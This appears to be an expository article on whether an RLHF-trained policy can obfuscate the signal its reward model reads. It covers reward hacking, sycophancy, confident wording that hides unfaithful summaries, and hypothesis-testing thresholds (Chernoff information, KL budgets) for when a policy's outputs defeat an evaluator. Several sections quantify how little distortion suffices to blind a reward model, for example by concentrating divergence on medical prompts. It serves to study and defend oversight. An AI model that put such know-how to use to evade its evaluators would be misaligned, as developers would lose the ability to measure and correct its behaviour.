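# Can a trained policy obfuscate the signal its reward model reads in RLHF?

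## How RLHF scores a policy's outputs, and what it would mean to obfuscate the score

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system, most often a language model, on people's judgements of its outputs. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three processes: people evaluate sample outputs, a second model learns to imitate their evaluations, and reinforcement learning adjusts the first model so that the second rates its outputs highly. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) popularised the method, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta later used it for their chatbots. It is useful for tasks that have no answer key because, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF, people can reliably pick the better of two answers long before they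 could write it themselves.

The reward model evaluates a policy using text that the policy itself writes. Training could therefore raise the scores by improving the outputs, or it could change the outputs so that the scores are less informative about quality.

### From comparisons to a score

The language model in training is the *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for whatever chooses the actions. Each action is the next token (a word or piece of a word), and the whole policy is a probability distribution over responses to a prompt. Sun and van der Schaar (2025), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training*, stress that this setting lacks a built-in reward. No rule marks an answer as helpful the way the rules of Go decide a win or a loss, so developers have to build the reward from human data.

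In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) applied RLHF to summaries of Reddit posts. Their *reference policy* was a language model fine-tuned on summaries that people had written. Paid labellers then chose the better of two summaries of the same post. The *reward model* was a copy of the language model with an added output layer that produces a single number, and the researchers trained it to predict the labellers' choices. The data were decent but noisy. Labellers agreed with the researchers 77% of the time, and the researchers agreed with one another 73% of the time.

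The step from choices to scores uses a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two responses, the probability that a person prefers A is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))).

Equal scores give 50%, a lead of one point gives 73%, and a lead of two points gives 88%. Elo ratings in chess work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings predicting how often the stronger one wins. Training adjusts the reward model to make people's choices as probable as possible under the formula. For each comparison, the penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.13 if the summary the labeller preferred leads by two points, and 2.13 if it trails by two points.

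The formula uses only the differences between scores, so adding ten points to every response's score would not change its predictions. Stiennon and colleagues therefore had to set the zero point by hand, at the average score of the human-written summaries. The score is also a single number. Lambert notes that the reward model compresses helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length into it, along with the annotators' own habits. Very different responses can get the same score. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a valid proof and a fabricated argument that receive equal reward from a flawed evaluator.

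A reward model's score can depend on tone. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, gave an open-source reward model answers to questions about capital cities and varied only the phrasing. Plain answers averaged 4.03, emphatic ones 0.82, and hedged ones −1.86. The human data behind the model also leaned slightly against hedges, which appeared in 5.02% of the texts that annotators rejected and 4.47% of those they chose. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, tested five newer reward models, including the leader of a standard benchmark. All five scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it began with "I'm not entirely sure". When the hedge came before the right answer instead, their accuracy at picking that answer fell by 22.6% on average.

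Suppose a summariser's reward model scores confident summaries above hedged ones, so that "she is leaving her job" scores higher than "she seems to be leaving her job".

### Training against the score

In the last stage of RLHF the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm makes high-scoring responses more probable. The score is not the whole of the objective. Training maximises

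average score − β × KL(policy ‖ reference policy),

where β is a number the developers choose and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. To compute it, take the logarithm of the ratio between the policy's probability for a response and the reference policy's, and average that over the responses the policy actually writes. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat.

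Two outcomes are enough to see it work. Say that for a certain post the reference policy writes a confident summary half the time and a hedged one half the time, while the trained policy writes the confident one 90% of the time. The divergence is

0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.529 − 0.161 = 0.368 nats.

The KL divergence of the trained policy from the reference policy would be zero if training had changed nothing, and ln 2, or 0.693 nats, if the trained policy never hedged. Swapping the two policies in the formula changes the result from 0.368 to 0.511 nats. If the reward model scores the confident summary one point higher than the hedged one, increasing its probability from 50% to 90% raises the average score by 0.4 and adds a penalty of 0.368β. The shift therefore improves the objective for any β below about 1.09.

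Stiennon and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty. It stops the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output, and it keeps the outputs close to those the reward model was trained on, where its scores have some basis. OpenAI applied the same penalty at each token when training InstructGPT, with the stated aim of limiting over-optimisation of the reward model (*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, 2022).

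*Best-of-n* optimizes against a reward model without further training. It draws n responses from the reference policy and keeps the one with the highest score. When no two responses have tied scores, its divergence from the reference policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 nats for two draws, 1.84 for sixteen, and 6.63 for 2,048, the most that Stiennon and colleagues used. Researchers use best-of-n as a simple baseline for reinforcement learning.

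Either way, the policy is optimised against a stand-in for quality, called the *proxy reward*. Checking whether quality also rose requires a better measure, the *gold reward*, which may be fresh human judgement or a stronger reward model used in place of the human. For example, in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) used a gold model of 70 billion parameters to produce the preference data, then trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on them. The set-up follows *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). Overoptimization is the common problem in which, past some point, the proxy reward keeps rising while the gold reward stalls or falls.

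### Who writes the evidence

The reward model's only input is the prompt and the finished response. It does not receive the policy's internal computation or the other responses the policy might have given, and it cannot look anything up. The policy writes all of this input except the prompt, which comes from a user or developer.

How much this matters depends on the task. A summariser's prompt contains the post, so a reward model could in principle check every claim in the summary against it. Whether it does depends on what it learned from the comparisons. For a medical question, the facts needed to judge the answer may appear in neither the prompt nor the response, so the reward model has to rely more on cues in the response, such as tone.

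### Improvement, exploitation and obfuscation

A rising average score can mean different things. Suppose the summariser has a crude reward model that gives one point to an unhedged summary, none to a hedged one, and an extra half point for a stock opening such as "Here is exactly what happened." Before training, half the summaries are faithful to the post. Unhedged wording is a useful sign of faithfulness at this stage, because 80% of the faithful summaries are unhedged and only 20% of the unfaithful ones are. The table shows three separate changes from this starting point. Its last column gives the probability that the score picks the faithful summary from a pair with one faithful and one unfaithful summary, with ties broken by a coin flip.

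| Policy | Faithful share | Average score, faithful | Average score, unfaithful | Average score, all | Score picks the faithful one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 50% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.50 | 80% |
| Improvement | 80% | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.68 | 80% |
| Exploitation | 50% | 1.3 | 0.7 | 1.00 | 80% |
| Obfuscation | 50% | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.80 | 50% |

*Improvement* is what the developers want. More summaries are faithful, and the average rises because faithful summaries tend to score well.

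*Exploitation* raises the score through an error in the reward model, without changing quality. Here, the policy does this by putting the stock opening on every summary. Stiennon and colleagues found a real error of this kind. On a forum for embarrassing stories, where nobody is asking for advice, their smaller reward model gave a summary a higher score with "What should I do?" added about two-thirds of the time. Their larger model did so about a quarter of the time. Exploitation produces the largest gain in the table, but the score still separates faithful summaries from unfaithful ones as well as before, because every summary gained the same half-point and only differences between scores matter.

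*Obfuscation* in the strict sense is a change in the policy's outputs that makes the score a weaker indicator of their quality. In the last row, the unfaithful summaries have lost most of their hedges and now sound as confident as the faithful ones, which have not changed. This is *one-sided imitation*, in which bad responses come to have the same score distribution as good ones. Before training, drawing two summaries and keeping the higher-scoring one would have raised the faithful share from 50% to 65%, but afterwards it would not raise the share at all. The reward also no longer favours faithful summaries over unfaithful ones, so it can't guide training towards them.

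Exploitation becomes obfuscation when the policy gains unearned points by changing a feature that had distinguished good outputs from bad ones. Hedging is such a feature in the example, because unfaithful summaries hedge four times as often as faithful ones. The stock opening is not. Removing hedges raises the scores only of summaries that contain them, so pressure towards confidence mostly benefits the unfaithful summaries and brings their scores closer to those of the faithful ones. If this continues until no summary hedges, every summary scores one point, faithful or not.

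Hedges in real model outputs carry a little information of this kind. When Zhou and colleagues put four-way multiple-choice questions to nine language models, answers with an expression of certainty were right 53% of the time and answers with a hedge 32%, where guessing would give 25%. RLHF can make expressed confidence less informative. In *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024) first showed that reward models score a response higher with a high confidence rating attached than with a low one, whether the response is good or bad. They then trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model against such a reward model, with some prompts asking it to state its confidence. On a set of science questions, its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 90.4%, but the chance that a right answer carried higher stated confidence than a wrong one fell from 61% to 50.5%, close to a coin flip.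 On a set of common-sense questions, accuracy rose by more than five points and the same chance fell from 59% to 51%.

So one training run can both improve quality and lose signal, which means a rise in quality doesn't prove that the signal survived. The result is limited as a case of obfuscation, though, because Leng and colleagues measured the policy's stated confidence, a cue a reward model might use, rather than the reward score itself. The effect also varied. With ordinary prompts that didn't ask for confidence, the same training left the cue slightly stronger on the science questions, and in a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model the losses were smaller or absent.

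Over-optimisation does not establish obfuscation. A policy could make every summary a little worse and add the stock opening to all of them. The proxy reward would rise and the gold reward would fall, but the ranking of the summaries would not change.

A drop in the reward model's accuracy is not conclusive evidence of obfuscation either. On pairs of summaries from the same policy, Stiennon and colleagues' larger reward model agreed with labellers 69.7% of the time before reinforcement learning and 62.3% after it. The labellers' agreement with each other also fell, from 70.8% to 60.4%, though the second figure has a wide margin of error. The summaries may have become closer in quality, which would make them harder for any judge to compare. To distinguish this from a loss of signal, one has to sort responses by a measure of quality independent of the reward model, then check whether the scores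 of the good and bad responses have moved closer together.

This can happen without the policy intending to hide anything. The summariser doesn't need to represent the reward model or recognise that hedges mark its weaker work. It produces some summaries with hedges and some without, the ones without score higher, and the update makes their phrasing more common. *The Polite Liar* (2025) similarly treats confident assertion in language models as behaviour acquired because raters reward text that looks like knowledge. A policy that did model its evaluator might find such changes faster, but the scores would lose the same information.

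The KL penalty works against obfuscation, because a policy that stays near its reference policy can change its outputs only so much. Statisticians can also calculate how far a body of evidence must shift before no test can distinguish two explanations of it. Is there a limit on how much of the reward signal a trained policy can erase, and can we measure it?

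## How much manipulation makes two explanations of the evidence indistinguishable

The limit comes from hypothesis testing, the branch of statistics for choosing between explanations of data. An observer uses evidence to choose between two explanations. An actor who wants the observer to fail can alter the evidence under either explanation, but only by a limited amount. If that amount is below a certain threshold, the observer can still reach any desired accuracy by collecting more samples. At or above the threshold, no number of samples helps.

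### How fast a test improves on untouched evidence

Suppose an observer receives a set of summaries that are either all faithful or all unfaithful, and can see only whether each one is hedged. As in the earlier example, 80% of faithful summaries are unhedged, compared with 20% of unfaithful ones. An observer who judges from one summary is wrong 20% of the time. With a majority vote over eleven summaries, the error rate falls to 1.2%.

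In general, the observer draws n independent samples, all from a distribution p or all from a distribution q, with each equally likely beforehand. The best test picks the distribution that makes the samples more probable. Its error is half the sum, over every possible sequence of samples, of the smaller of the two probabilities. The smaller of two positive numbers a and b is never more than a^α b^(1−α), for any α between 0 and 1. Because the samples are independent, substituting this into the sum splits it into n identical factors:

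error ≤ ½ (Σ p^α q^(1−α))^n,

where Σ runs over the possible values of one sample. Every α gives a valid bound, and the best α gives the tightest one. The *Chernoff information* is

C = max over α of −log Σ p^α q^(1−α),

so the error is at most ½ exp(−nC). Herman Chernoff showed in 1952 that no test can improve on this rate. As Brandão, Harrow and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial hypothesis testing and a quantum Stein's Lemma for restricted measurements*, point out, the rate also doesn't depend on how likely each explanation was at the start.

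For the pile of summaries, the best α is ½. The sum is √(0.8 × 0.2) + √(0.2 × 0.8) = 0.8, so C is −ln 0.8, or 0.223 nats. Each additional summary multiplies the error bound by 0.8, so after 51 summaries it is below six in a million.

### The cheapest way to make two distributions identical

The same number C is also the price of defeating the test. To make p and q indistinguishable, an actor has to move both of them to some common distribution r. Moving p there costs D(r‖p), the KL divergence of r from p, and moving q costs D(r‖q). The new distribution comes first in each expression, as the trained policy does in the KL penalty of RLHF. If the same budget applies to both moves, it has to cover the larger of the two costs. The cheapest choice of r then costs exactly

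C = min over r of max( D(r‖p), D(r‖q) ).

In *Revisiting Chernoff Information with Likelihood Ratio Exponential Families*, Nielsen (2022) interprets the Chernoff information between p and q as the radius of the smallest ball containing both, with KL divergence in place of distance.

The proof is short. Multiply p^α by q^(1−α) for each outcome, then divide by the total, Z, so that the results add up to one. This is the *geometric mixture* of p and q with weight α, written m here. Expanding the logarithms shows that for any r,

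α D(r‖p) + (1−α) D(r‖q) = D(r‖m) − log Z.

A KL divergence is never negative, so the weighted average of the two costs is at least −log Z, and the larger cost is at least that average. This holds for every α, and C is the maximum of −log Z over α, so the larger cost is at least C whichever r the actor chooses.

It remains to find an r for which neither D(r‖p) nor D(r‖q) exceeds C. Setting r equal to m, the geometric mixture at the maximising α, makes D(r‖m) zero, so the weighted average of the two divergences is exactly C. At a maximum, the slope of −log Z with respect to α is zero. That slope equals D(r‖p) − D(r‖q), so both divergences equal C. If p and q do not give non-zero probability to the same outcomes, the two divergences can differ. Brandão and colleagues therefore add the condition that they do, which a referee found missing from a textbook version of the theorem.

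In the summary example, the geometric mixture is an even split between hedged and unhedged. Moving the faithful pile from 80% unhedged to 50% costs

0.5 × ln(0.5/0.8) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.2) = 0.223 nats,

and moving the unfaithful pile up from 20% costs the same. The meeting point is not always halfway. For a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1 and another with mean 1 and variance 2, Nielsen finds that the best weight on the first is about 0.42. Where no formula is available, Nielsen's method starts at α = ½, checks which of p and q is further from the mixture, and moves α towards that one, halving the interval each time. Twenty steps locate the best α to within a millionth.

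Now give the actor a budget of ε nats for each distribution. The distributions within reach of p form a *KL ball* of radius ε around it, and those within reach of q form another. The actor can make the evidence identical under both explanations exactly when the two balls share a point, which happens when

ε ≥ C.

At ε = C, the balls touch at one point, the geometric mixture. For ε ≥ C, the samples have the same distribution whichever explanation is true, so every test is wrong half the time on average.

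This threshold assumes that the actor can move both distributions. An actor who can change only the unfaithful summaries has to move them to 80% unhedged. This one-sided imitation requires a divergence of D(p‖q) = 0.832 nats, almost four times as much as moving both distributions to a midpoint.

### Tests built for altered evidence

In 1965, long before RLHF, Peter Huber worked out how to choose between two distributions when a small part of the data might be corrupt. The ordinary test divides each sample's probability under one explanation by its probability under the other, then multiplies these likelihood ratios together, so a single extreme sample can outweigh all the rest. Huber's test clips every ratio at an upper and a lower limit so that no sample counts for too much. He proved that this is the best protection against the worst case at any sample size, and extended the theory with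 Volker Strassen in 1973, as Gül (2026) recounts in *Asymptotically Minimax Robust Likelihood Ratio Test*.

Huber measured corruption by the share of the data that could come from anywhere, or by similar distances. Levy (2007), in *Robust hypothesis testing with a relative entropy tolerance*, instead used balls defined by KL divergence (another name for relative entropy). Levy argued that Huber's approach suits data with outliers, while KL balls suit a model that is slightly wrong throughout.

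Levy's theorem covers a single sample. It assumes that the two original distributions are mirror images of each other and that their likelihood ratio increases monotonically. It also requires ε to be smaller than the KL divergence from either distribution to their equal-weight geometric mixture. Levy includes this condition to keep the two balls from intersecting. For mirror-image distributions, that divergence is the Chernoff information C, so the condition is ε < C.

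Levy found the pair of altered distributions that harms the observer most when manipulation is below the threshold. Each has three segments. In the middle segment, both follow the geometric mixture, so a reading there doesn't help the observer tell them apart. In the outer segments, each distribution keeps its original shape, but the actor enlarges the tail on the other distribution's side, where the observer will misread it.

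Levy's main example has two normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a standard deviation of 1. Their Chernoff information, which is the budget needed for complete confusion, is 0.5 nats, and the actor has a fifth of that, 0.1. The middle segment runs from −0.608 to 0.608 and, calculating from Levy's formulas, contains 38% of readings. Outside it the likelihood ratio shrinks by a factor of 3.4, so a reading that used to favour one explanation by ten to one now favours it by about three to one. The observer's error on a single reading doubles from 16% to 32%, which is about halfway to the 50% error of a coin flip.

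The best response to this attack is partly random. In the middle segment, Levy's observer picks one of the explanations at random, with odds that shift gradually from one to the other. A sharp cut-off at zero would do equally well against this pair of distributions, but an actor who knew about the cut-off could move probability across it, which would raise the error to 34% in the example.

### An actor who reacts to earlier samples

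So far the actor has chosen one altered distribution for each explanation and kept to it. A more capable actor could choose each sample's distribution after seeing all the earlier samples. For instance, after a run of revealing samples, it could make the next few misleading.

Brandão and colleagues proved that this does not slow the observer's progress in the long run if the distributions available to the actor under each explanation form a closed convex set. A set of distributions is convex if it contains every mixture of its members. The observer's error then falls at a rate equal to the smallest Chernoff information between a distribution from one set and a distribution from the other. An actor who picks that closest pair at the start and keeps it does just as well.

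To see why, call the closest pair p\* and q\*, and their Chernoff information C\*. The observer only checks whether the samples are more probable under p\* or q\*, ignoring the actor's possible tactics. Suppose the second explanation is true. For each sample, raise the ratio p\*/q\* to the power of the maximising α, then multiply the results over all samples. By convexity, each round's factor averages at most exp(−C\*), whichever distribution the actor picks. This bound holds even if the actor's choice depends on past samples, so after n rounds the average product is at most exp(−nC\*). The observer errs only if the product reaches 1. A nonnegative quantity reaches 1 with probability no greater than its average, so the probability of error is at most exp(−nC\*). The same argument works in reverse when the first explanation is true.

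Brandão and colleagues use coins to show why convexity matters. Suppose that under one explanation the actor may use any coin with a probability of heads up to 1/3, and under the other any coin with a probability of at least 2/3. Telling these explanations apart is no harder than telling an actor who always uses the 1/3 coin from one who always uses the 2/3 coin. But suppose instead that under one explanation the coin is fair, and under the other the actor has exactly two coins, with probabilities 1/3 and 2/3. If the actor picks one of the two at random before each toss, the results are identical to a fair coin's. An actor with only a few options may therefore be harder to detect than each option alone suggests, so the observer has to consider mixtures of them too.

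KL balls are convex, so this trick gains nothing there. Any mixture of two distributions within ε of p is also within ε of p. The threshold ε ≥ C therefore holds against adaptive actors as well, provided that they stay within the budget at every step. (The theorem is for samples with finitely many possible values.)

Adaptive observers have a similar problem. *Composite Classical and Quantum Channel Discrimination* (Bergh, Datta and Salzmann, 2023) studies testers who choose the inputs to an unknown system and can base each choice on earlier results. It finds that, in the classical case, adapting the inputs can reduce one type of error faster than choosing them all in advance, but only if the sets of possible systems are not convex.

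### How much signal a partial budget removes

An actor who cannot make the evidence identical can still make it much less useful. In the summary example, suppose the actor moves the faithful pile from 80% unhedged to 60%, and the unfaithful pile from 20% to 40%. This takes 0.105 nats per pile, a little under half of the 0.223 needed to make the piles identical, but it cuts the Chernoff information between them by more than 90%, to 0.020 nats. The observer then needs about eleven times as many summaries for the same accuracy.

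Normal distributions give a formula for this. Let p and q have the same variance and means d standard deviations apart. Then

Σ p^α q^(1−α) = exp(−α(1−α)d²/2),

with the sum now an integral. The exponent is largest in size at α = ½, which gives

C = d²/8.

Shifting the mean of a normal distribution by s standard deviations costs s²/2 nats, so a budget of ε pays for a shift of √(2ε). If the actor moves both means inward by this much, the remaining distance is d − 2√(2ε). Since d is 2√(2C), that distance equals 2√2 × (√C − √ε). Squaring it and dividing by 8 gives the Chernoff information that remains:

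(√C − √ε)².

With C = 1 and ε = 0.25, the formula gives 0.25 nats of remaining evidence, less than the 0.75 that C − ε would give if each nat of manipulation cancelled a nat of evidence. The means start 2.83 standard deviations apart, and the actor moves each one 0.71 toward the other, which reduces the distance to 1.41. Halving the distance leaves a quarter of the Chernoff information, because C grows with the square of the distance.

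The first part of the budget does the most damage, as the table shows.

| Budget as a share of C | Signal left if the loss were linear | Signal left after shifting the means | Samples needed for the same accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99% | 81% | 1.2 times as many |
| 10% | 90% | 47% | 2.1 times |
| 25% | 75% | 25% | 4 times |
| 50% | 50% | 9% | 12 times |
| 81% | 19% | 1% | 100 times |
| 100% | 0% | 0% | no number is enough |

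Once the manipulation budget reaches C, even unlimited data no longer help an observer tell the two explanations apart. Most observers have limited data, so they may fail well before that point.

An actor can leave the observer with slightly less Chernoff information than the formula's (√C − √ε)², because shifting the means is not quite the most damaging way to use the budget. Gül derived the worst-case distributions for many samples by searching the two KL balls for the pair with the smallest Chernoff information. For normal distributions with means −1 and 1 and a budget of 0.1 nats, as in Levy's example, the worst-case pair looked normal on a graph, but curve fitting showed that it was not.

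The best manipulation also depends on how many samples the observer will see. In this example, shifting the means is the stronger attack when there are many samples, because it leaves 0.153 nats of the original 0.5, while Levy's three-segment distributions leave 0.187. With a single sample, Levy's distributions are stronger, producing an error of 32% compared with 29% for the shift. Gül also showed that a test for KL balls that Dabak and Johnson designed for large samples in the 1990s does not give the best worst-case protection with large samples. Researchers were still correcting the theory of what happens below the threshold in 2026, although the threshold itself follows from a few lines of algebra.

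### Fathi's witness capacity and obfuscation capacity

Kevin Fathi restated the threshold in *Sharp Verification Boundary for Pairwise Social Choice under Strategic Evidence Distortion*, a preprint posted in January 2026 and revised repeatedly until April. The paper is about social choice, the study of how groups turn individual judgements into collective decisions. A group has to rank two alternatives, and the right ranking depends on which of several *frames*, or interpretations of the situation, is correct. For example, a town might be choosing between two flood defences, where one model of the river favours a wall and another favours a reservoir. Evidence could reveal the correct frame, but someone with a stake in the decision can distort the evidence.

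The preprint compares *witness capacity* with *obfuscation capacity*, which is the actor's KL budget ε from above. Witness capacity is the smallest Chernoff information between the undistorted evidence under a frame that favours one alternative and under a frame that favours the other, taken over all such pairs of frames. If three pairs have Chernoff information of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.05 nats, the witness capacity is 0.05 nats, because the actor needs to confuse only one pair.

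If obfuscation capacity equals or exceeds witness capacity, the actor can produce the same evidence under two frames that call for opposite rankings. Any rule the group uses will then be wrong at least half the time under one of those frames, however much evidence the group collects. If obfuscation capacity is smaller, the error falls exponentially as evidence accumulates. Fathi gives the exact rate as the smallest Chernoff information between any two distributions that the actor can produce under frames with opposite rankings, the same quantity Gül minimises.

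Fathi calls the threshold a "Nyquist limit", after a result in signal processing. If a recorder samples a sound too rarely, a high note and a low note can produce identical samples (aliasing). Recording for longer at the same rate doesn't distinguish the notes, just as more evidence of the same kind doesn't distinguish the frames. The analogy extends no further, because the Nyquist limit concerns how often a signal is sampled and involves no adversary.

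Most of the mathematics is classical. With one frame on each side, the threshold is the minimax formula for Chernoff information, and for mirror-image distributions it is the condition in Levy's theorem. Taking the smallest value over several pairs of frames is a small extension. Fathi credits Huber and Strassen with the underlying theory of robust tests. Fathi says the link to social choice and RLHF is new, as is treating the failure of a targeted measure as a contest between two capacities.

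Fathi also applies the threshold to payments. Suppose the group tries to make an actor reveal the correct frame by rewarding or fining it, and the actor wants the same decision under every frame. If the actor can make the evidence identical, its incentives are the same under every frame, so no payment scheme can give it a strict reason to behave differently under different frames. If the evidence stays distinguishable, Fathi constructs a scheme with a penalty large enough to make honesty the better choice.

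Fathi became less optimistic about the problem over successive versions. An early version, *The Informational Basis of Social Choice under Model Uncertainty*, showed that a group could identify the frame from comparisons with further alternatives, with an error of at most exp(−nC). It included an actor who obscured the evidence, but the threat of an audit limited that actor's manipulation. Fathi later added the inequality between the capacities and argued that an actor who knows in advance which evidence the group will use can distort exactly that evidence.

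The claim that matters most in practice is Fathi's result that switching costs, which penalize the actor for changing tactics, do not move the threshold. To make the evidence identical, the actor only has to adopt the common distribution r under both frames and stay there, so it never incurs these costs. It also gains nothing by varying the distortion over time under a budget that applies on average. Switching costs for the observer can do harm, however, because an auditor who is penalized for changing tests will use a narrower range of them.

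Fathi also makes a much broader claim, that compliance burdens, retraining costs and friction of any size are useless against a competent adversary. The argument about switching doesn't support that. It covers penalties for changing tactics, but a penalty that grows with the distance from the original evidence can make the actor settle for a smaller distortion. If that distortion is below C, the observer can learn from the evidence again. A large enough one-time penalty could also stop the actor from starting at all. The KL penalty in RLHF, to which Fathi also applies the inequality, is a penalty on distance.

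## Which assumptions of the limit hold in RLHF

Fathi applies the inequality to RLHF by reinterpreting its terms. The competing explanations are possible facts about an output, such as whether a summary is faithful or unfaithful. The evidence is whatever the reward model reads. The actor is the policy, and its obfuscation capacity is the KL shift that training allows. If that capacity reaches the witness capacity, good and bad outputs can look identical to the reward model, and scoring more of them would not help. Fathi classes RLHF as a "transparent" setting, in which the actor knows in advance which measure will judge it.

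In the abstract of the preprint's March 2026 version, Fathi reports a simulation in which accuracy was 100% under an incentive to classify correctly. It was 50%, no better than guessing, when the incentive was to hack the reward, or score well without doing the task. Fathi concludes that powerful optimisers are a threat only when their objective rewards sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear).

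Whoever codes a simulation decides which incentive applies, but a real reward model can mix the two incentives. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that if annotators prefer responses that go along with their premises, a reward model can learn from their comparisons that agreement is good. The policy then has a reason to agree. Sycophancy often increases after this kind of training and tends to be greater in larger models, so Fathi is probably right about where the pressure comes from. This doesn't show that a real policy can erase a real reward model's signal, because the theorem behind the simulation makes six assumptions that RLHF may not meet.

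### The reward model is a single test

The theorem's observer can use any test, including the best one against the manipulation it faces. A reward model, however, is a single learned function that is usually fixed while the policy trains and may ignore much of a response's content.

Suppose that unfaithful summaries also tend to mention a name that does not occur in the post, and that this cue is independent of hedging and separates the two piles equally well. An observer who checks both cues gets 0.446 nats of Chernoff information per summary, while a reward model that uses only hedging gets 0.223. If the policy makes hedging equally common in both piles, the reward model gets no information, but an observer who checks names still gets 0.223 nats. The policy has then hidden the signal from the reward model with half the distortion that the theorem requires for hiding it from every observer.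 This example is typical because computing a score from a response can lower the Chernoff information but never raise it.

A fixed test can also do worse than chance. Suppose the unfaithful summaries keep losing hedges until 95% of them are unhedged, compared with 80% of the faithful ones. Confidence is now a sign of unfaithfulness, and an observer who knew this could reverse the rule. But the reward model still favors unhedged summaries, so when it compares a faithful summary with an unfaithful one, it picks the faithful one only 42.5% of the time.

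Real reward models are also limited by their learned representation of a response, which determines which responses they can score differently. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Pourpart, 2026) also points out that when annotators disagree, their pooled preferences can form a cycle, with A preferred to B, B to C and C to A, which no single score can reproduce. The RLHF Book's *Lecture 9* calls reward-model accuracy "a proxy for a proxy", because the model approximates data that are themselves incomplete.

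Small errors also matter more when the signal is weak. Xu (2025) proves in *The Policy Cliff* that when several actions have nearly equal value, a tiny change in the reward can abruptly switch which policy is optimal. As the scores of good and bad responses converge, errors that were once too small to matter can therefore determine which kind the policy writes. Xu also proves that adding an entropy term, which rewards the policy for staying random, makes its behaviour change smoothly with the reward. The KL penalty contains such a term, so RLHF has some protection against sudden jumps, but not against a steady drift in the wrong direction.

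The theorem's boundary is therefore too generous to a reward model, which can fail well before the policy has spent the full witness capacity.

### Only the bad responses gain by imitating

The smallest change that makes two groups of outputs identical is to move both to a midpoint. In the running example, faithful summaries would have to hedge more often. RLHF gives the policy no reason to do that, since a faithful summary that gains a hedge loses a point. Instead, it pushes unfaithful summaries to imitate faithful ones.

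Researchers in signal processing treat these as different attacks. *Detection Games Under Fully Active Adversaries* (Tondi, Merhav and Barni, 2018) studies an attacker who distorts the evidence whichever explanation is true, such as a forger who removes one camera's fingerprint from a photo and plants another's. *Source Distinguishability under Distortion-Limited Attack* (Barni and Tondi, 2014) lets the attacker alter only one source, to make it pass for the other. It defines a "security margin", the largest average change per sample at which the defender can still tell the two apart. This margin equals the earth mover distance, which is the least work needed to reshape one distribution into the other, counting work as the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. Some models of gaming have the same asymmetry. In one setting in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic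 Agents* (2022), only people whom a classifier ought to reject alter their features.

Let p be the score distribution of good responses and q that of bad ones. One-sided imitation, which changes only the bad responses so that their scores follow p, requires a divergence of D(p‖q) nats. If both distributions are normal with equal variance and their means are d standard deviations apart, this divergence is d²/2. Their Chernoff information C is d²/8, so imitation requires exactly 4C. The factor is four because the bad distribution has to move the whole distance instead of half of it, and the divergence grows with the square of the distance. Tondi and colleagues derive the same factor as an upper bound when they measure distortion by squared distance. With an ordinary distance, the attacker needs only twice the distortion, because only the sum of the distortions on the two sides matters.

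When the distributions are not Gaussian, the ratio depends on what bad answers have to imitate. Suppose half of good answers contain a citation that supports their claim, and 1% of bad answers do. The Chernoff information is 0.27 nats, but bad answers need a KL shift of 1.61 nats to match the good answers' citation rate, about six times as much. If instead half of bad answers contain a phrase that occurs in 1% of good ones, the Chernoff information is again 0.27 nats, but reducing the phrase to that rate takes a shift of only 0.64 nats. Losing a sign of poor work takes a smaller shift than acquiring a rare mark of good work, and no finite KL shift can imitate a mark that never occurs in the reference policy's bad answers.

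The assumption of two-sided movement, that the actor shifts both its good and its bad responses, fails in RLHF, and this favours the developers. An actor willing to make its good work look worse needs a budget of only C. A policy that only follows the reward won't do that, so it needs the larger budget D(good‖bad) on its bad responses.

### Good and bad responses share one reference policy

In the theorem, each explanation has its own undistorted evidence, and the actor can shift the evidence up to ε nats away from it. RLHF measures a single divergence from a single reference policy, whose outputs are already a mix of good and bad.

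Let w be the share of good responses, and suppose training does not change it. Write p′ and q′ for the score distributions of good and bad responses after training. The chain rule for KL divergence then gives

KL(policy ‖ reference policy) ≥ w D(p′‖p) + (1−w) D(q′‖q).

The left side can be larger because the policy may also change its wording in ways that do not affect the score. The right side weights each pile by its size, so one-sided imitation, which leaves p alone and turns q into p, can require a total divergence of as little as (1−w) D(p‖q).

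If half the summaries are unfaithful, making them imitate the faithful ones takes 0.832 nats of KL divergence on that half, or 0.416 nats for the policy as a whole. If only 5% are unfaithful, the policy needs 0.042 nats, less than a fifth of the witness capacity C of 0.223 nats, and the disguise is still complete. The better the reference policy, the less divergence it takes to disguise the failures that remain. Changing the faithful summaries as well hardly helps in the 5% case. By the identity used to derive the limit, the smallest divergence that makes the two groups identical is −ln Σ p^w q^(1−w), which never exceeds C and is 0.040 nats here.

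The divergence is also an average over prompts. A policy could match the reference policy on nine prompts in ten and diverge from it by ten times the average on the rest, perhaps on medical questions where the reward model has the least information to base a score on.

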